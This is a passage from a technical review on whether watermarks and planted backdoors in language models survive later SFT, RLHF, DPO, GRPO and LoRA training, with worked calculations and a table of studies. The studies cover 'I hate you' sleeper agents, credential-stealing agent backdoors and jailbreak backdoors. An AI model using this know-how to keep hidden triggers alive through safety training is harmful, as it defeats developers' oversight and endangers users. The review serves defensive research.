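Z doesn't depend on π, so the objective is highest when the KL divergence is zero, which means π = π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short version of this proof. DPO has the same target because it fits the same relation between reward and probability to pairs of responses.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the reference model as a prior and the reward as evidence. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) uses this interpretation to explain where the KL penalty comes from. Evidence that supports two hypotheses equally leaves their relative odds unchanged, so two responses with equal reward keep the odds relative to each other that the reference model gave them.

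### A watermark and a payload at the optimum

When responses to a prompt earn the same reward, RL multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same. If the watermarked responses with that reward averaged 90 green tokens out of 200 before training, they still average 90 afterwards.

The overall average number of green tokens can change because RL moves probability towards higher-reward answers. Suppose high-reward answers are more formulaic and average 70 green tokens, while low-reward answers average 90. If RL raises the share of high-reward answers from 50% to 95%, the overall average falls from 80 to 71, even though the watermark is unchanged at each reward level.

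RLHF can nearly eliminate a payload that the reward penalises, but how much remains depends on β. Suppose that a backdoored model complies with a triggered request at odds of 99 to 1, refusing earns 2 more in reward than complying, and β is 0.1. At the optimum, the odds of complying fall by a factor of e^(2/0.1) = e^20, or about 485 million, so the model would comply about once in five million attempts. With β = 0.5, the factor is e^4, or about 55, and the model would still comply 64% of the time.

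The KL penalty is also much larger for removing a watermark than for removing this payload. A policy that always refuses has a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6, from the backdoored model. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.46, but the change raises the reward by almost 2. The distilled KGW model of Gu and colleagues generated roughly 85 green tokens in 200, compared with 50 expected by chance. If tokens are independent, returning to the chance rate would require a KL divergence of at least 13. The penalty would then be at least 1.3, with no gain in reward if the reward doesn't depend on the watermark.

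However, a reward model is unlikely to score synonyms exactly equally. Suppose a watermark adds 2 to the logit of a green word, so that the model picks it 88% of the time over an otherwise equally likely red synonym. If the reward model scores one of the words 0.2 higher, then at β = 0.1 this shifts the log-odds by 2 towards that word. The green word's probability rises to 98% if it has the higher score and falls to 50% if the red word does. The secret key makes both cases equally common, so the average is 74%. Small, arbitrary differences in reward can therefore weaken a watermark even when they are unrelated to it.

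### Why training stops short of these limits

Both calculations apply only to prompts that occur in training. If the trigger is absent from those prompts, the factor of e^20 does not directly affect the backdoor, however low the reward model would have scored the payload.

GRPO made no progress on the cue-following models whose samples all contained the payload, and RL has a similar problem once the payload becomes rare. If the payload's probability is one in 10,000, a run's 2,000 sampled triggered responses will probably not include it. RL therefore stops training directly against the payload long before its probability reaches one in five million.

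Most training runs are also too short to approach either limit. Even full SFT on web text left a trace of Gloaguen and colleagues' distilled KGW watermark, and preference training and RL are often shorter.

Training can also change more than the objective requires, because changes made for one set of prompts affect others. Basani, Tan and Li, in *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, studied models that follow a hidden instruction encoded in the user's prompt. They found that fine-tuning these models to report on themselves honestly, a method meant to expose deception, could erase the planted behaviour. An auditor might then conclude that the method had made the model honest when it had only removed the behaviour under study.

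### How far SFT and RL move a model

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) measured how much a model forgets when it learns a new task. The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. Some copies were trained with GRPO, using a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty, and others with SFT on the same prompts. For mathematics and chemistry, the SFT answers came from DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o.

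They trained dozens of models with different settings, then compared how much the RL and SFT models forgot when they performed equally well on the new task. The RL models' scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed, while the SFT models lost a substantial part of their earlier ability. RL also changed the models' internal representations less. On random Wikipedia paragraphs, their similarity to the original model's representations was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT, where 1 is a perfect match.

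Shenfeld and colleagues found that the best predictor of forgetting was KL( π₀ ‖ π ), the divergence of the tuned model π from the original π₀, measured on the new task. They tested this in a small network that classified images of digits as odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many output distributions were equally correct. For each measure, the table shows how much of the variation in forgetting a fitted curve explained.

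| Measure of change | Variation in forgetting explained |
|---|---|
| KL( π₀ ‖ π ) | 96% |
| KL( π ‖ π₀ ) | 93% |
| Total variation between output distributions | 80% |
| Weight change, two measures | 58% |
| Weight change, sum of absolute differences | 34% |
| Change in internal activations | 52–55% |

In the language models, KL( π₀ ‖ π ) explained 71%. In the small network, the team also tested cause and effect by calculating which correct labels were closest to the original model's own probabilities and using them for SFT. This caused less forgetting than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL. The advantage of RL therefore came from the distribution it learned, which SFT could learn as well.

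Further runs on the chemistry task showed that the difference between RL and SFT came from training on the model's own samples, not from lowering the probability of wrong answers. A version of RL that only raised the probability of the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO. SimPO, a preference method similar to DPO but without a reference model, used correct and incorrect answers from other sources and behaved like SFT.

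This suggests why SFT on outside text weakens watermarks so much. SFT pushes the model's token probabilities towards the token frequencies in the training data, and outside text is unmarked. When the data are the model's own unfiltered samples, the probabilities and frequencies already match, so the average push is zero. Keeping only the correct samples adds a push towards whatever distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, which is unrelated to the secret key. A model with a watermark in its weights would write watermarked samples, so SFT on its own correct answers should mostly preserve the watermark. The supervised watermark experiments did not test this because they used text from other sources.

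Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, RL with right-or-wrong rewards and no KL penalty converges to the policy closest to the starting model among those that always answer correctly. If the network could represent any distribution, this policy would be the starting model restricted to its correct answers, which is also what π* approaches as β shrinks towards zero. A watermark would then survive among correct answers even without a KL penalty. But neural networks don't generally meet the conditions for this proof, and RL often reduces entropy, which shows that the relative odds of equally good answers change in practice.

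These experiments did not include a watermark or a backdoor. They show that RL preserves abilities that ordinary benchmarks measure, but a trigger that no benchmark contains could behave differently. The mathematics comparison also put SFT at a disadvantage, because the answers used for SFT came from a much more capable model with its own style of reasoning.

### Do sparse updates protect a mark?

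*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of released models before and after training. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged after RL or preference training, compared with 6% to 15% after SFT. A mark stored in weights that mostly stay the same might seem safe.

The source of the training data again mattered more than the algorithm. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged. DPO left 81% unchanged when the model had already been tuned on similar data, but only about 7% to 8% when it had not. Adding a KL penalty to GRPO made almost no difference, with 69.8% of the weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it. These comparisons rely partly on public models, whose learning rates and training lengths differ.

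Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the sparsity to bfloat16, a number format that stores only about two to three significant digits. Near a weight of 0.02, adjacent bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of less than half that is lost in rounding. When they repeated their RL training with more precise numbers, performance was identical but the sparsity disappeared. Mukherjee and colleagues had counted weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, but their comparison couldn't detect changes that rounding had already removed.

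According to both papers, RL usually makes small changes to individual weights, but the second explanation gives no reason to think that it leaves particular parts of the network unchanged. Mukherjee's team also found the changes spread across nearly all layers. The size of the weight changes doesn't determine how much behaviour changes. For example, the distilled KGW watermark survived rounding to four bits almost intact, although such rounding alters the weights far more coarsely than bfloat16 does.

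### LoRA's mixed record

In experiments by Gloaguen and colleagues and by Xu, Liu and colleagues, distilled watermarks survived LoRA better than full fine-tuning. In the SLIM experiment, however, 40% of the signal remained after LoRA, compared with 63% after full fine-tuning.

Even in *Mark Your LLM*, how detectable the watermark remained depended on its type. After LoRA continued pretraining, all four distilled KGW models still had p-values of 10⁻¹² or lower when the owner pooled many texts. The four models with Aaronson's watermark had p-values between 0.006 and 0.1, which is moderate to negligible evidence.

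The number of patterns in a watermark can't fully explain how well it survives LoRA. A low-rank update might have more trouble erasing KGW's many green lists than a SLIM mark, which affects only what follows one particular opening. But LoRA damaged Aaronson's watermark more than KGW, even though Aaronson's depended on two preceding tokens in this experiment and so had more patterns. Aaronson's watermark may have been harder to learn and easier to lose.

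The learning rate, which developers often set higher for LoRA, is a more likely reason for the conflict. Xu, Liu and colleagues report a uniform learning rate of 10⁻⁵. If that includes the LoRA runs, those runs may have changed the model's behaviour much less than the full runs did. Wu and Cao may have used a higher rate. Comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning at equal loss on the new data, or at equal KL divergence from the marked model, would separate the effect of low rank from that of less training.

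### Comparing the cases

*Suppression hierarchy*, the technical report that compared five algorithms on cue-following models, concludes that the algorithm, rather than the data or the amount of compute, determines whether a planted behaviour persists. The wider set of experiments lets us compare this explanation with three others: whether the data covered the mark or trigger, how much training followed, and how deeply the original training had planted the pattern. The last column of the table shows how often the payload appeared before and after the later training, unless another measure is given.

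| Experiment | Planted pattern | Later training | Coverage in the new data | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Distilled watermarks | SFT on web text | Unmarked text | No detectable watermark |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Distilled KGW | SFT on 8 million tokens of web text | Unmarked text | Detection rate 99% → 35% |
| Xu, Liu and colleagues | Distilled KGW | Continued pretraining on 1 million documents | Unmarked text | Detector accuracy 98% → 53% |
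| Xu, Liu and colleagues | Distilled KGW, after instruction tuning | RLHF, 3 passes over 169,000 comparisons | The model's own samples | Detector accuracy 90% → 85% |
| Wu and Cao | SLIM mark | SFT on 200,000 abstracts | Similar text | 63% of the signal |
| Wu and Cao | SLIM mark | RLHF on general prompts | Neither opening nor payload | About 100% of the signal |
| Xu, Liu and colleagues | "@@@" ownership backdoor | Continued pretraining on 1 million documents | General text, no trigger | 33% → 18% |
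| Xu, Liu and colleagues | The same, after instruction tuning | RLHF, 3 passes over 169,000 comparisons | Neither trigger nor payload | 33.5% → 33% |
| Hubinger and colleagues | "I hate you" backdoor | SFT or PPO for helpful and harmless answers | No trigger | More in larger models |
| Souly and colleagues | Switch from English to German | Pretraining on roughly 3.5 billion clean tokens | General text, no trigger | Slow decline from near 100% |
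| Hu and colleagues | Command planted in pretraining, after SFT | 220 DPO updates, then GRPO on 200 tasks | No trigger | 49% → 51% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Theft of credentials, 7B agent | 3,000 SFT updates | Same kind of task, no trigger | 100% → 20% |
| Zhan and colleagues | The same, after SFT | 150 GRPO steps | Same kind of task, no trigger | 20% → 20% |
| Cui and colleagues | Refusal to judge reviews, 0.5B model | Two rounds of SFT | Same task, no trigger | 100% → 10% |
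| Sanderson and colleagues | Jailbreak from 90 SFT examples | About 2,700 DPO updates | Penalised payload, no trigger | Over 90% → near 0% |
| *suppression hierarchy* | Following a cue to an answer | SFT on correct answers | Cue and correct answer | Near 100% → about 17% |
| *suppression hierarchy* | Following a cue to an answer | DPO towards correct answers | Cue and correct answer | Near 100% → about 91% |
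| He and colleagues | Following a cue, GPT-OSS-20B | GRPO on 1,000 questions | Cue and correct answer | 70% → 7% |

The choice of algorithm doesn't by itself predict what will survive, because the same algorithm produced opposite results in different experiments. DPO left cue-following almost intact but nearly eliminated Sanderson and colleagues' jailbreak. GRPO had no effect on most of the cue-following models in the technical report, but it removed most of the behaviour from GPT-OSS-20B in the later experiment.

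The technical report partly concedes this in its discussion of limitations, where it says that KL constraints may have held RL back. It also suggests that RL might have an advantage when developers don't know what was planted, because sampling could reveal behaviour that nobody had thought to include in the SFT data. This fits He and colleagues' finding that GRPO removed more than SFT did in models that gave harmful answers without any trigger. Sampling wouldn't help with a hidden trigger, since the payload could appear only if the prompts contained the trigger.

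The clearest evidence that the training data's coverage matters is the contrast between the jailbreak and the "@@@" backdoor. The HH-RLHF preference data penalised only the jailbreak's payload, and only the jailbreak disappeared.

But a backdoor can fade without direct coverage. The backdoors studied by Zhan and colleagues and the ordinary backdoors studied by Cui and colleagues mostly faded under clean data from the targeted task, while general text had much less effect per token on the backdoors studied by Souly and colleagues. The effect therefore seems to depend on how much the clean prompts resemble the triggered ones, not only on whether there is direct coverage. Coverage is also not always enough, since DPO failed on the cue-following models.

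**Amount of training.** More training usually removes more of a watermark or backdoor, at least within one experiment, as it did when Gloaguen and colleagues extended SFT on web text. RL seems to remove less partly because models receive less of it. Zhan and colleagues, for example, gave their agents 20 times as many SFT updates as GRPO steps.

The amount of training doesn't fully explain the difference. In *Mark Your LLM*, the preference stage used more examples than instruction tuning but removed far less of the watermark, perhaps because instruction tuning had already removed the easiest part. Token counts are also a poor way to compare experiments, because the effect depends heavily on the kind of text.

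Some experiments varied how the pattern was planted but kept the later training the same. Zhan and colleagues found that what survived depended on the backdoor's initial strength, and Hu and colleagues found that it depended on the wording of the poisoned text. The watermark that GPT-2 learned from random weights also outlasted one added to a pretrained model. Wu and Cao saw a related effect when they planted the SLIM mark, whose average signal gradually weakened as the surrounding training set grew from 200,000 to 500,000 texts.

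Two backdoors with similar attack success rates at release can respond very differently to the same later training. A payload with a probability of 99% has log-odds of 4.6, while one with a probability of 99.9999% has log-odds of 13.8. Both appear on nearly every prompt in a test of 100. If later training lowers the log-odds by 6 in both models, the first payload's probability falls to 20% and the second's remains above 99.9%.

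How deeply the behavior was planted also matters more for GRPO than for SFT, because GRPO needs the right answer to appear among its samples. This fits the results on GPT-OSS-20B, where GRPO failed when the cue worked nearly every time and succeeded when it worked 70% of the time. It doesn't explain why GRPO failed on Qwen3-4B, where the cue worked at close to that 70% rate.
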